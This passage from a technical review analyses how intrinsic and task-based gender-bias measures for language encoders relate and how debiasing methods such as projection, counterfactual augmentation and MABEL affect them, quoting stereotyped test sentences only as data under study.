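Orgad and colleagues measured compression on the same biographies they used to measure bias in occupation prediction. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) repeated the comparison but measured compression on WinoBias sentences. The $R^2$ between compression and one bias score fell from 0.567 to 0.025. With WinoBias, none of the nine bias scores had an $R^2$ above 0.030, whereas five had exceeded 0.29 with the biographies.

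They conclude that an intrinsic measurement should use data closely related to the task. That is reasonable, but the experiment may not isolate the effect of the text. If they probed WinoBias as in the earlier coreference experiment, the probe predicted an occupation's stereotyped gender instead of a person's stated gender, and it read the vector of a single word instead of the start marker. In that case, the correlation could have vanished because the two scores no longer concerned the same information. Probing a different collection of biographies would be a cleaner test.

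*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes the general point that how well a classifier can extract a protected attribute depends on the evaluation data as well as the model.

The choice of data can change extrinsic scores just as much. Orgad and Belinkov tested one occupation classifier on the original biographies and on a subsample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap in precision was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on the balanced one.

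An invented example shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of nurses of either gender, but also wrongly labels 30 women and 5 men as nurses. If the test set contains 900 female and 100 male nurses, precision is 810/840, or 96%, for women and 90/95, or 95%, for men. Removing 800 of the female nurses lowers women's precision to 90/120, or 75%, although the classifier still makes the same 30 mistakes. The gap in true positive rates is less sensitive to such changes, and its correlation with the share of women changed only from 0.78 to 0.75. An intrinsic measure that agreed with the precision gap on one test set would disagree with it on the other.

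### The same stereotypes in two formats

If mismatched content were the whole problem, two tests of exactly the same stereotypes should agree. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability*, checked this using WinoQueer, a test based on harmful claims that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. (The first version of their paper had the more neutral title *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. The results here come from the version of January 2026.)

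WinoQueer scores word probabilities as CrowS-Pairs does, but without subtracting 50, so a score of 50 means no preference between minority and majority groups. Felkner and colleagues turned the claims in WinoQueer into WinoQueer-NLI, which has 38,144 sets of three sentences. One set has the premises "Sarah is pansexual" and "Sarah is straight" and the hypothesis "Sarah lacks moral fiber". The right answer is neutral for both premises.

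The researchers tested 17 models from seven families, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Nine of the models also had two debiased versions, giving 35 data points. An entailment model gives three probabilities for each premise, so there are many ways to decide which premise it treats worse, and the researchers tried 11 scoring rules. The best had an $R^2$ of only 0.14 with the word-probability score ($p = 0.027$), which would not be significant after correcting for 11 tests.

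The rules also gave conflicting results. Only 10 of the 55 possible pairs of rules had an $R^2$ of 0.5 or more, and Felkner and colleagues conclude that entailment scores are brittle. RoBERTa Large, for example, scored 76.5 by one rule, which suggests a strong bias against LGBTQ+ people, and 36.9 by another, which suggests the reverse.

Much of this disagreement has a simple explanation, which is that the rules treat contradiction differently. Let $E$, $N$ and $C$ be the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction. One rule compares $E - N$ for the two premises. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, $E - N$ equals $2E + C - 1$, so contradicting a harmful claim counts half as much towards bias as endorsing it. Another rule compares $E - C$, so contradiction counts fully against bias. The same rearrangement works for the other rules that compare the two premises' probabilities:

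| Quantity in the rule | Equivalent comparison | $R^2$ with word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $E - N$ | $2E + C$ | 0.140 |
| $E - N - 0.5C$ | $2E + 0.5C$ | 0.137 |
| $E$ | $E$ | 0.068 |
| $E - 0.5N - C$ | $1.5E - 0.5C$ | 0.012 |
| $E - C$ | $E - C$ | 0.000 |

RoBERTa Large was apparently more likely to label harmful claims as contradictions when the premise described a straight or cisgender person. This counts as bias against the minority under the $E - C$ rule but against the majority under the $E - N$ rule.

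The $R^2$ values fall steadily down the table as the scoring rules count contradiction less towards bias and then against it. This may be because a word such as "sinful" becomes easier to predict near an LGBTQ+ identity if the training text often discusses the two together, whether the writers call the identity sinful or deny that it is. Word probabilities would then reflect any connection between the identity and the claim that it is sinful. An entailment model separates endorsing a claim from rejecting it, and only the rules that add the two together resemble the older score. But with 35 related data points and such low $R^2$ values, the trend could also be chance.

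Some of the disagreement is numerical. Another rule compares $E - N - C$, which equals $2E - 1$ because the three probabilities sum to 1, so it must give the same result as comparing $E$. But the published scores for GPT-2 XL under the two rules are 66.5 and 60.5. Rounding of very small probabilities could produce this difference, and it would add noise to the other scores too.

Entailment scores often rose after debiasing while word-probability scores always fell, which worries Felkner and colleagues. An entailment score of 50 means no preference, so a rise towards 50 from below is an improvement. The entailment scores of the three models they single out all rose in this way. RoBERTa Large, for example, went from 36.9 to 46.9 after training on news about LGBTQ+ people.

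Word-probability scores also depended more on whether the comparison group was called "straight", "heterosexual" or "cis", while entailment scores depended more on the particular claim, such as "are deviant". Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so random variation between runs may also have lowered the correlations. Their test runs in the opposite direction from NLI-bias, going from an identity to a stereotype rather than from an occupation to a gender.

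### Bias about people and performance for people

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that a model's associations with a group and its usefulness to that group are separate properties. They call a model fair if it performs equally well for different groups of users.

Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, south, east and west, who share a language of seven words. Southerners use "northern" as a negative word, and northerners never use it. A sentiment classifier trained on the groups' texts learns that "northern" is negative, which is a bias against the north. If a developer removes this association, the classifier works no better for northerners, since their texts don't contain the word. It may work worse for southerners, because it has lost a clue to what they mean.

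Debiasing the word would help people from the north only if they used it more often than others, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this premise the in-group affinity assumption and cite evidence against it. Democrats on Twitter, for instance, mention Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans do. Cabello and colleagues accept slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed as the one clear exception.

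They also compared 13 language models using three association measures: Kurita's method and the versions of SEAT by Tan and Celis and by Lauscher and colleagues. To measure fairness, they had people and models fill in a missing word, and checked whether each model's guesses matched men's or women's answers more closely. They report that the association and fairness scores are uncorrelated, but give only the signs of the correlations and deliberately leave out their size.

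If the direction of the bias is ignored, five of the six correlations calculated from the published scores are between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between Lauscher and colleagues' version of SEAT and one of the two performance gaps, is 0.61, which would be significant for 13 independent models. One such result among six could be chance, but the data don't rule out a link. The thought experiment is the stronger part of the argument, because one possible case is enough to show that a model can have one property without the other.

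This argument doesn't directly explain the weak correlations with STS-bias and NLI-bias. Both tests measure how a model handles sentences about women and men, not how well it works for women and men who use it. Cabello and colleagues make the same distinction and say that their results are separate from those of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and of Kaneko and colleagues. If they are right, a model could do well on intrinsic measures and on both tests and still work worse for users of one gender.

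### Which explanations does the evidence support?

The evidence is strongest for the role of the task layer, because the experiment with an unchanged encoder doesn't depend on a correlation. That experiment shows that an intrinsic score can't fully determine bias on a task, but it doesn't show how much of the usual disagreement comes from the task layer.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two kinds of measure test different stereotypes. In two studies with different models and measures, correlations rose when both tests covered the same stereotypes, most of all when the task depended directly on the words in the intrinsic test. Matching should therefore be promising for STS-bias. A researcher could fill WEAT's lists with the 60 occupations from STS-bias and the words "man" and "woman", so that both scores concerned the same associations. Matching is less promising for NLI-bias,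 since the model must also decide how a changed subject affects the truth of a sentence.

The evidence on text and format is harder to interpret. Changing the dataset may also have changed what the probe extracted, and the entailment scores for WinoQueer disagreed partly because of their formulas. Still, testing identical stereotypes did not produce similar scores, so matching the content is not enough to make the measures agree.

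Measures of the same kind also often disagree. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* reports a correlation of −0.6 between two measures of biased output. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests of model outputs on ten leading models and found that the tests ranked the models differently. If two extrinsic measures rank models differently, no intrinsic measure can predict both of them well.

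## Does debiasing the encoder lower bias on the tasks?

Debiasing experiments test whether reducing bias in the encoder reduces bias on the tasks more directly than correlations across models do, because they compare the same model before and after debiasing. The results depend on the method and the test. Several methods lower STS-bias, but the findings for NLI-bias conflict, and bias in biography classifiers hardly changes.

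### Removing a gender direction

Dev and colleagues used projection, which deletes one direction from every word vector. They subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a gender direction $g$. Each word vector $w$ then becomes

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\, g$$

The product $w \cdot g$ measures how far the vector extends along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that component. In two dimensions, if $g$ is (1, 0), a vector of (−0.3, 0.8) for "nurse" becomes (0, 0.8). The words "man" and "woman" lose their gender component too, although gender is part of their meaning.

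The table gives the Fraction Neutral (FN) on the gender pairs of NLI-bias, including the control with random directions.

| Model and place of removal | Unchanged | Gender direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, all word vectors | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| ELMo, all three layers | 0.391 | 0.419 | 0.412 |
| ELMo, first layer only | 0.391 | 0.502 | 0.402 |
| BERT, input vectors, only when testing | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.388 |
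| BERT, input vectors, in training and testing | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.296 |

Removing the gender direction from GloVe embeddings made a clear difference to measured bias, while removing random directions made almost none. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs rose slightly, from 86.98% to 87.20%.

In ELMo's first layer and BERT's input vectors, each word or piece of a word has one fixed vector, whatever its context. Projection lowered bias when the researchers applied it only to ELMo's first layer, but applying it to all three layers was hardly better than removing a random direction. This may be because, in the three-layer version, they removed a direction from each layer only after ELMo had computed its upper layers from unmodified word vectors. By then, the upper layers may have spread gender information over other directions.

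The BERT result is less certain because random directions lowered FN so much in the last row. One random direction out of 768 should hardly matter, so the drop may come from retraining the model. In that case, the average of the eight random trials, 0.296, could be a better estimate for an ordinary BERT than the single result of 0.397. The spread of those trials would show whether 0.526 is outside the normal variation.

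The method also worked in GloVe for nationality, where FN rose from 0.760 to 0.887, and for religion, where it rose from 0.765 to 0.894. The researchers derived each direction from eight words, such as "French" and "Korean" for nationality, and the effect carried over to the other words they tested. In ELMo's first layer, however, removing the nationality direction lowered FN from 0.776 to 0.745.

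### Projection deeper inside BERT

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, removed gender directions from BERT's last layers and from its final sentence vector. They found the directions by comparing the vectors of sentences that differ only in gender. They made 74 versions of BERT by varying the layers, the number of directions and the strength of the removal.

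They scored each version on 10,824 NLI-bias pairs with

$$\eta = \text{FN} \times \text{parity}$$

where parity is the share of the 164 occupations for which the model gives the same answer for both genders. The table shows the unmodified model and four of the 74 versions.

| Version of BERT | FN | Parity | $\eta$ | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.384 | 0.098 | 0.038 | 0.889 |
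| Changed only in the sentence vector | 0.561 | 0.220 | 0.123 | 0.846 |
| Researchers' choice | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.649 | 0.837 |
| Highest $\eta$ | 0.964 | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.697 |
| High parity, few neutral answers | 0.078 | 0.939 | 0.073 | 0.820 |

The version with the highest $\eta$ labels 96% of the pairs neutral, but it gets only 70% of ordinary SNLI pairs right, against 89% for the unmodified model. All six versions with an $\eta$ above 0.8 score below 75% on SNLI. They may just be labeling too many pairs neutral, and a breakdown of their SNLI errors by label would show whether they are.

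Dawkins and colleagues therefore count a version as usable only if it loses no more than 5% of its SNLI accuracy. The version they present as best loses 5.2 percentage points, so it narrowly misses this limit. The best version that meets it still shows a large improvement, with an $\eta$ of 0.526 and an FN of 0.757, and a moderate loss of accuracy, to 0.850 on SNLI.

In the last row of the table, the model gives women and men the same answer for 94% of occupations, but the answer is rarely neutral. This version therefore looks much more biased than the unmodified BERT when measured by FN, and much less biased when measured by parity.

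The researchers also measured intrinsic bias, using StereoSet items in which BERT judges whether one sentence could follow another. They added a gender-swapped copy of every item so that unrelated preferences, such as for shorter sentences, would cancel out. Across 76 models, the rank correlation between this measure and $\eta$ was 0.04 ($p$ = 0.73). Projection could lower either kind of bias, but the best settings for one were not the best for the other. All 76 models are variants of one BERT, and some had lost much of their ability to judge entailment, so the correlation may be different among the usable ones.

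### More dropout, or gender-swapped text

Webster and colleagues changed how the encoder learns instead of editing its vectors. In one method, they trained the public model further on Wikipedia with more dropout, which switches off parts of the network during training. They reasoned that this interrupts the mechanism that links words in a sentence, and so weakens associations between them. In the other method, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), they added copies of sentences with the gender swapped, so that "the man who pioneered the church" became "the woman who pioneered the church". They then trained a new model from scratch on the originals and the copies.

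The table gives the results for the Large versions of BERT and ALBERT. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | BERT | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-bias, $r$ | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Pronouns, $r$ | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Biographies, slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
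| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both methods lowered STS-bias in both models, and CDA lowered it much more than dropout did. The figures for dropout probably overstate the reduction a little, because the researchers tried several dropout rates and reported the ones with the lowest bias scores.

In ALBERT, STS-bias fell while both versions of DisCo, the intrinsic measure, rose. A developer who judged the new ALBERT models by DisCo alone would have rejected them, even though they were less biased on two of the three tasks.

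CDA has an advantage on STS-bias because its word list includes "man" and "woman", the two words the test compares. The list contains no first names, and BERT's DisCo score for names barely fell after CDA. To see how far the effect spreads, Webster and colleagues trained another BERT on text in which they had replaced names beginning with A to M by names of a random gender. The DisCo score dropped from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names, but only from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z, which they had left unchanged. A version of STS-bias with "Maria" and "James" in place of "woman" and "man" would be a harder test of CDA.

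CDA sometimes overcorrected and made $r$ negative when the researchers trained a public model further on the swapped sentences alone.

Neither method helped with the biographies. The slope in the table measures how steeply the gap between women and men in the classifier's true positive rate rises with the share of women in an occupation. Webster and colleagues warn that the occupation labels contain errors, but they also suggest another explanation. A model with no concept of gender would get a perfect score on the other tests but might not on the biographies, because people may describe women and men differently, and a model may have to know this to identify their occupations equally well.

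### Swapped sentences with more context

Swapping gendered words mechanically can produce unnatural text, and training on it may harm the model's language ability. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by having a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each sentence with more context after the swap. The researchers then discarded the 30% of sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to the model being debiased, and trained that model on the rest.

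The table gives the intrinsic results. The first and third columns show how often the model prefers a stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The second shows how often it prefers a meaningful option to an unrelated one.

| Model | StereoSet, stereotype | StereoSet, language | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| BERT, CDA with context | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
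| GPT-2 | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, CDA with context | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

The added context mainly protects the model's language ability and has little further effect on bias. BERT did better with context than with plain CDA on a variant of STS-bias, but about equally well with either on NLI-bias and the biographies. GPT-2 did about equally well with either on all three tasks. An improvement of roughly one point in the intrinsic scores is unlikely to change the task results much, so these results are weak evidence of whether the two kinds of measure change together.

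### Three methods on seven models

Kaneko and colleagues made the widest comparison of scores before and after debiasing, using the seven original models and 21 debiased versions from their correlation study. They tested dropout, CDA and a method now usually called Context-Debias. Context-Debias pushes the vectors of other words towards right angles with those of gendered words in every layer, while a penalty keeps all vectors close to their original values.

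Debiasing lowered the intrinsic scores, and it lowered STS-bias in almost all the models, but NLI-bias and the gap on the biographies task often grew. In one BERT Base model, Context-Debias lowered all three intrinsic scores but raised bias on all three tasks. The researchers suspect that STS-bias improved because its training set is small, giving a model less opportunity to relearn bias. It has 5,700 examples, compared with 251,000 for the biographies and 392,700 for entailment.

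The rise in NLI-bias need not contradict the projection results, because Dev and colleagues reported FN, whereas Kaneko and colleagues reported the FN gap. If a model answers neutral for 10% of the pairs with either gender before debiasing, and for 60% of the pairs with women and 70% of those with men afterwards, FN rises from 0.10 to 0.65. That is a large improvement in FN, but the gap grows from 0 to 0.10.

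Something like this may have happened with Context-Debias. When He and colleagues tested it on NLI-bias, FN rose from 0.879 to 0.906, which counts as less bias on that score. Separate FN values for women and men, before and after debiasing, would show whether Kaneko and colleagues' models treated women worse than before or just answered neutral more often.

### Training on entailment pairs

MABEL, the method of He and colleagues, uses entailment data to debias the encoder before anyone fine-tunes it. They took SNLI and MNLI pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis and at least one sentence contains a gendered word, and made a gender-swapped copy of each pair. Training then combines three goals:

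- A contrastive loss pulls the vector of each premise towards that of its own hypothesis and away from those of other hypotheses.
- An alignment loss makes the original pair and its swapped copy equally similar.
- Predicting hidden words preserves the model's language ability.

The alignment loss for $m$ pairs is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( \cos(\hat{p}_i, \hat{h}_i) - \cos(p_i, h_i) \big)^2$$

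where $p_i$ and $h_i$ are the vectors of a premise and its hypothesis, and the hats mark the swapped copies. If "A woman is cooking" and "A woman is making food" have a cosine of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the same sentences about a man also have a cosine of 0.8. This is close to what STS-bias demands, so that test would have suited MABEL well, but the researchers chose NLI-bias. They compared MABEL with Context-Debias and two other methods. Sent-Debias removes gender directions from the sentence vector, and FairFil passes the vector through a filter trained on gender-swapped sentences.

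| Model | FN | Share of pairs with neutral above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.879 | 0.798 |
| FairFil | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Context-Debias | 0.906 | 0.857 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.911 | 0.788 |
| MABEL | 0.977 | 0.935 |

MABEL is clearly the best model in the table. But even the unmodified BERT there has an FN of 0.879, far above the 0.526 of the best debiased model of Dev and colleagues, although all these models are BERT Base fine-tuned on SNLI. This difference is several times larger than the gain from MABEL, and may come from the choice of test pairs or the length of training. FN values from different papers therefore can't show which debiasing method works best. Changes within a paper may be more comparable. Sent-Debias raised FN by about 0.03 both here and in the experiments of Dawkins and colleagues, where BERT started at only 0.384.

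How much MABEL reduces bias on the biographies depends on the score. The overall difference between women's and men's true positive rates fell by about half, from 1.189 to 0.599. The root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations, where opposite gaps cannot cancel out, fell only from 0.144 to 0.132.

### Does entailment training give an advantage on an entailment test?

MABEL learns from the same kind of data that researchers use to fine-tune models for NLI-bias. Its high FN could therefore come from extra practice with entailment instead of weaker stereotypes. He and colleagues did not set out to test this, but they repeated the training with other kinds of sentence pairs:

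| Pairs that the model learned to bring together | FN |
|---|---|
| Entailment, SNLI and MNLI | 0.983 |
| Entailment, SNLI only | 0.973 |
| Neutral, SNLI | 0.945 |
| Similar questions from the website Quora | 0.938 |
| Entailment, MNLI only | 0.927 |
| Each sentence with itself | 0.809 |
| Machine-made paraphrases | 0.783 |
| Contradiction, SNLI | 0.723 |

Entailment data is not essential, since Quora questions, which have no entailment labels, worked slightly better than the entailment pairs from MNLI. SNLI pairs also did better than MNLI pairs, perhaps because the researchers later fine-tuned every model on SNLI and seeing the same dataset twice gives a small advantage.

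When MABEL was trained without the alignment loss, its FN was 0.890, barely above the 0.879 of ordinary BERT, although it still learned from gender-swapped entailment pairs. Without the contrastive loss, its FN was 0.884. Training on entailment pairs alone evidently does not produce MABEL's gain. MABEL is also not noticeably better at entailment in general, since it classifies 84.5% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 84.3% for BERT.

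He et al. plotted the encoder's vectors and found that MABEL had moved words such as "man" and "woman" closer together. A model that confuses these words may answer neutral even when a change of gender makes the hypothesis false, which could make it look less biased in these comparisons. Dev's companion test, SIRT, would detect this error because neutral is never the right answer there.

### Entailment labels and similarity scores

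Luo and Glass (2023) argued more broadly in *Logic Against Bias* that encoders trained to judge similarity absorb stereotypes because stereotyped ideas often occur together in text, while models trained on entailment learn logic instead. They did not use NLI-bias, but one of their tests is similar. It checks, for 65 occupations, whether a model links sentences such as "The person is a nurse" more often to women or to men.

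The study compared ordinary BERT and RoBERTa with encoders trained using SimCSE, a method for producing good similarity scores, and with classifiers trained on MNLI. In the table, 100 means that the model links occupations to both genders equally often.

| Model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3 | 72.7 |
| SimCSE, trained without labelled pairs | 68.8 | 55.9 |
| SimCSE, trained with entailment data | 30.5 | 42.9 |
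| Entailment classifier, by probability | 68.6 | 87.5 |
| Entailment classifier, by label | 98.4 | 95.8 |

Luo and Glass conclude that learning entailment reduces bias without any explicit debiasing. But the version of SimCSE in the third row also learned from entailment data, which it used to learn which sentences are similar, and it has the lowest scores in the table. So entailment data does not reduce bias by itself, which fits MABEL's poor result without the alignment loss.

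The last two rows come from the same classifiers, scored in different ways. When the researchers compared probabilities, a slightly higher probability of entailment for one gender counted as a preference, but when they compared labels, two neutral answers counted as a tie. BERT's classifier scores 68.6 by probability and 98.4 by label. Two contradictions would also tie, so a high score by label doesn't mean that the model answers correctly. Software that uses only the label would avoid most of the bias, but software that ranks people by probability would not.

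The original BERT's score of 91.3 may also be misleading, because a model that can hardly tell the genders apart will appear to treat them equally. In a separate test, the original BERT correctly identified words such as "uncle" and "aunt" as masculine or feminine only 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

### Is the bias gone, or only hidden?

In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues used a probe, as Orgad and colleagues did, to look for gender information that debiasing had left in the vectors. They trained the probe to separate the vectors of female and male words, then used it to predict the stereotyped gender of words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The table shows their results for BERT Large, including the gap in true positive rates when the model classified biographies.

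| Version | SEAT effect size | Kurita's probability score | Probe accuracy | Gap on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.78 | 0.135 |
| Context-Debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 0.62 | 0.140 |
| Sent-Debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.76 | 0.132 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.75 | 0.132 |

The two intrinsic measures give opposite results, so a developer could make either debiasing method look successful by choosing the measure. Context-Debias removed most of the bias measured by SEAT, and Sent-Debias removed none of it. Under Kurita's method, Context-Debias increased the bias and Sent-Debias more than halved it.

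Sent-Debias is the clearest case of hidden bias. The probe was almost as accurate as before, but its average confidence fell from 0.20 above even odds to 0.02 above. The method greatly weakened the gender signal without changing its direction, and a task layer can learn to amplify a weak signal.

Context-Debias seems to have removed more, since the probe's accuracy dropped to 0.62. The word lists contain 21 female and 32 male entries, so a probe that always answered "male" would be right about 60% of the time if every entry counted equally. But the lists come from the researchers who designed Context-Debias, so it may have learned to neutralise these particular words.

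None of the three methods clearly changed the gap on the biographies. The differences were at most 0.005, while the standard deviations over ten test splits were 0.02 to 0.03. Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining such methods with changes to the task's own training data. Adding gender-swapped copies of the biographies lowered the gap to 0.122, or to 0.116 when combined with CDA in the encoder, but these reductions were no larger than the standard deviations.

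Another of their measurements suggests why the gap persists. They swapped the gendered words and names in each test biography and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. The average change was 0.051 for the original model and only 0.007 with Sent-Debias. Gendered words and names therefore had little direct effect on the debiased model's predictions, yet it still recognised women and men in the same occupation at different rates. The remaining gap must come largely from other differences between the biographies, such as the work they mention, which the swap leaves unchanged.

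## What happens to bias when a model is fine-tuned or prompted?

After debiasing an encoder, developers usually fine-tune it on a task, and the training data may contain stereotypes. Kaneko and colleagues argue that debiased models relearn bias this way, while Webster and colleagues report that their models resisted it. Prompting avoids this problem because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any bias in the answers comes from the existing model or the prompt.

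### Biased sentences and biased labels

Kaneko and colleagues point out that either the text or the label of a training example can carry a bias. "All Muslims are terrorists" is prejudiced whatever its label. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are harmless, but if someone labels the pair as entailment, a model can learn that nurses are women. In a similarity dataset, a model would learn the same bias from human ratings that put nurses closer to women than to men.

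Fine-tuning adjusts an encoder's weights to predict labels better, so the effect of biased labels is clearer than the effect of biased sentences. Kaneko and colleagues describe a model that learns from biased sentences by predicting hidden words, but the models in their experiments learned only to predict labels. In that kind of training, a biased sentence affects the model only if its wording helps to predict the label.

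They counted feminine and masculine words to see how unbalanced the training data was. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the feminine count divided by the masculine count, so 0 would mean equal numbers.

| Training data | Feminine words | Masculine words | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 1,304 | 2,126 | −0.49 |
| Biographies | 20,720 | 35,412 | −0.54 |
| MNLI | 55,588 | 139,575 | −0.92 |

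MNLI has about 2.5 masculine words for every feminine one, and STS-B has 1.6. The published ratios of −0.48, −0.53 and −0.91 differ slightly from the ratios calculated from the counts.

Ranking the three datasets by the number of models whose bias went up after debiasing gives the same order as ranking them by imbalance. Kaneko and colleagues find this interesting, but it is weak evidence that the imbalance is responsible, because two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. Ranking the datasets by size also gives the same order, and the researchers suggest size as an explanation elsewhere in the paper.

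The ratio also doesn't measure stereotypes. A dataset could mention men twice as often as women and still show as many male nurses as female ones. Training on it might teach a model to treat men as the default, which is different from linking particular jobs to particular genders. The counts probably leave out most pronouns, because they include only 56,132 gendered words for about 251,000 biographies, and most biographies contain "he" or "she".

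### Stereotypes in the hypotheses of SNLI

Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, examined which words go together in SNLI, where crowd workers wrote hypotheses after reading a photo caption. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w_1, w_2) = \log \frac{P(w_1, w_2)}{P(w_1)\,P(w_2)}$$

Here $w_1$ is a word in the premise and $w_2$ is a word in the hypothesis. PMI is 0 if the two words are unrelated. If they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Pairing premise words with hypothesis words focuses the measure on what the workers added to the captions.

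The workers used "hairdresser" unusually often after captions that mentioned "woman", and "gossip" and "husbands" after captions that mentioned "women". The top words for "men" included "supervisors" and "contractors", but these two associations were not statistically significant. Some hypotheses were openly prejudiced, such as "The Muslims are terrorists", which one worker wrote for a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca.

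The gender stereotypes seemed strongest in hypotheses labelled neutral, where "gossip" again stood out for women and "engineers" for men. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking workers for something that might be true invites stereotypes, because the caption hardly limits what they can write.

But the neutral label should make these stereotypes less harmful to a model's NLI-bias score. If the premise mentions a woman, the hypothesis calls her a hairdresser and the label is neutral, the model learns that the stereotyped conclusion doesn't follow. Neutral is also the correct answer in NLI-bias, although its premises state the occupation and its hypotheses the gender. Stereotypes under the entailment label would be more likely to raise the score. "Computers" was significantly associated with men in entailed hypotheses, but these often restate the caption, so the association may come from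 the photos. Rudinger and colleagues studied only SNLI, so their results don't show which stereotypes MNLI contains.

Stereotypes persist when language models replace crowd workers in writing hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, the words most strongly linked to "woman" in these hypotheses include "cradling", "sewing" and "baby", while those for "man" include "diving" and "swinging".

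### Two sets of relearning curves

Both Webster and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues measured bias repeatedly during fine-tuning. In both experiments it grew, in ordinary and debiased models alike (though Webster and colleagues note that it sometimes stayed at zero). They disagree about whether debiased models keep an advantage. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Webster and colleagues | Kaneko and colleagues |
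|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT Large | BERT Base, RoBERTa Large |
| Gender-swapped text (CDA) | New model trained from scratch on Wikipedia, 1,000,000 steps | Extra training on news commentary |
| More dropout | Extra training on Wikipedia, 100,000 steps | Extra training on news commentary |
| Third method | None | Context-Debias |
| Tasks | Similarity | Similarity, entailment, biographies |
| STS-bias score | Correlation with women's share of each job | Size of the difference between ratings |
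| Debiased models compared with the original | Less biased | Sometimes more biased, even early in fine-tuning |

The two groups' dropout experiments are the most closely matched, since both used the same dropout rates and started from a public model. Webster and colleagues' dropout model stayed less biased than ordinary BERT on STS-B, so a model can have some resistance to bias without being trained from scratch. Their CDA model, which they trained from scratch, had the lowest correlations. Webster and colleagues' debiasing may also have changed the encoder more thoroughly because Wikipedia is far larger and more varied than news commentary.

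The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the only task they share is sentence similarity, and on that task Kaneko and colleagues also found less bias in almost all their debiased models. Most of the bad results came from the entailment and biography tasks. Some debiased models were already more biased than the original at the first measurements, which suggests that debiasing had never worked for that task.

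Bias scores tend to start low in any model, so a score that rises during fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model is learning stereotypes from the task data. Before a model can rate similarity, its ratings are close to arbitrary and can't follow the labour statistics. Before it learns to use the neutral label, the difference between its neutral answers for women and for men (the FN gap) must be close to 0. The score may then rise simply because the task layer learns to use associations that the encoder already contained.

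Webster and colleagues' other experiment is some evidence for this explanation. They fine-tuned BERT Large with between 0 and 23 of its 24 layers frozen, meaning that training could not change them. The debiased models had lower correlations than the ordinary one however many layers were frozen, even when only the last layer and the task layer could change. In that setting, much of the difference must come from the encoders as they were before fine-tuning. The CDA model also kept its accuracy, whereas the dropout model became less accurate when many layers were frozen, so extra dropout had apparently removed some useful information.

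A better test would be to fine-tune a model on task data in which each occupation appears equally often with women and men. If bias rose as much as it does with the usual data, the stereotypes would have to come mainly from the encoder. Neither group reports such a test.

Kaneko and colleagues' curves also cover very different amounts of training. They measured bias every 500 steps up to 5,500 steps on each task. With the batch sizes they considered, that is between 15 and 62 passes through STS-B, but less than one pass through MNLI. When choosing settings for their main results, they tried at most five passes. The later part of the STS-B curve therefore shows bias after unusually long training, while the MNLI curve covers only the beginning of training.

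### Debiasing on one task before training on another

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether reducing bias on one task also helps on the next, and concluded that the effect survives in part. They used one model, RoBERTa Base, and six datasets covering three kinds of bias. Kaneko and colleagues incorrectly cite this work as arguing that fine-tuning does not affect debiased models. They also describe it as limited to one model and two datasets about gender, which is right about the model but not the datasets.

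The method has two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on one task while reducing its bias. They then discarded the task layer, added a new one and fine-tuned the model on a second task in the ordinary way. For hate speech, the loss in the first stage was

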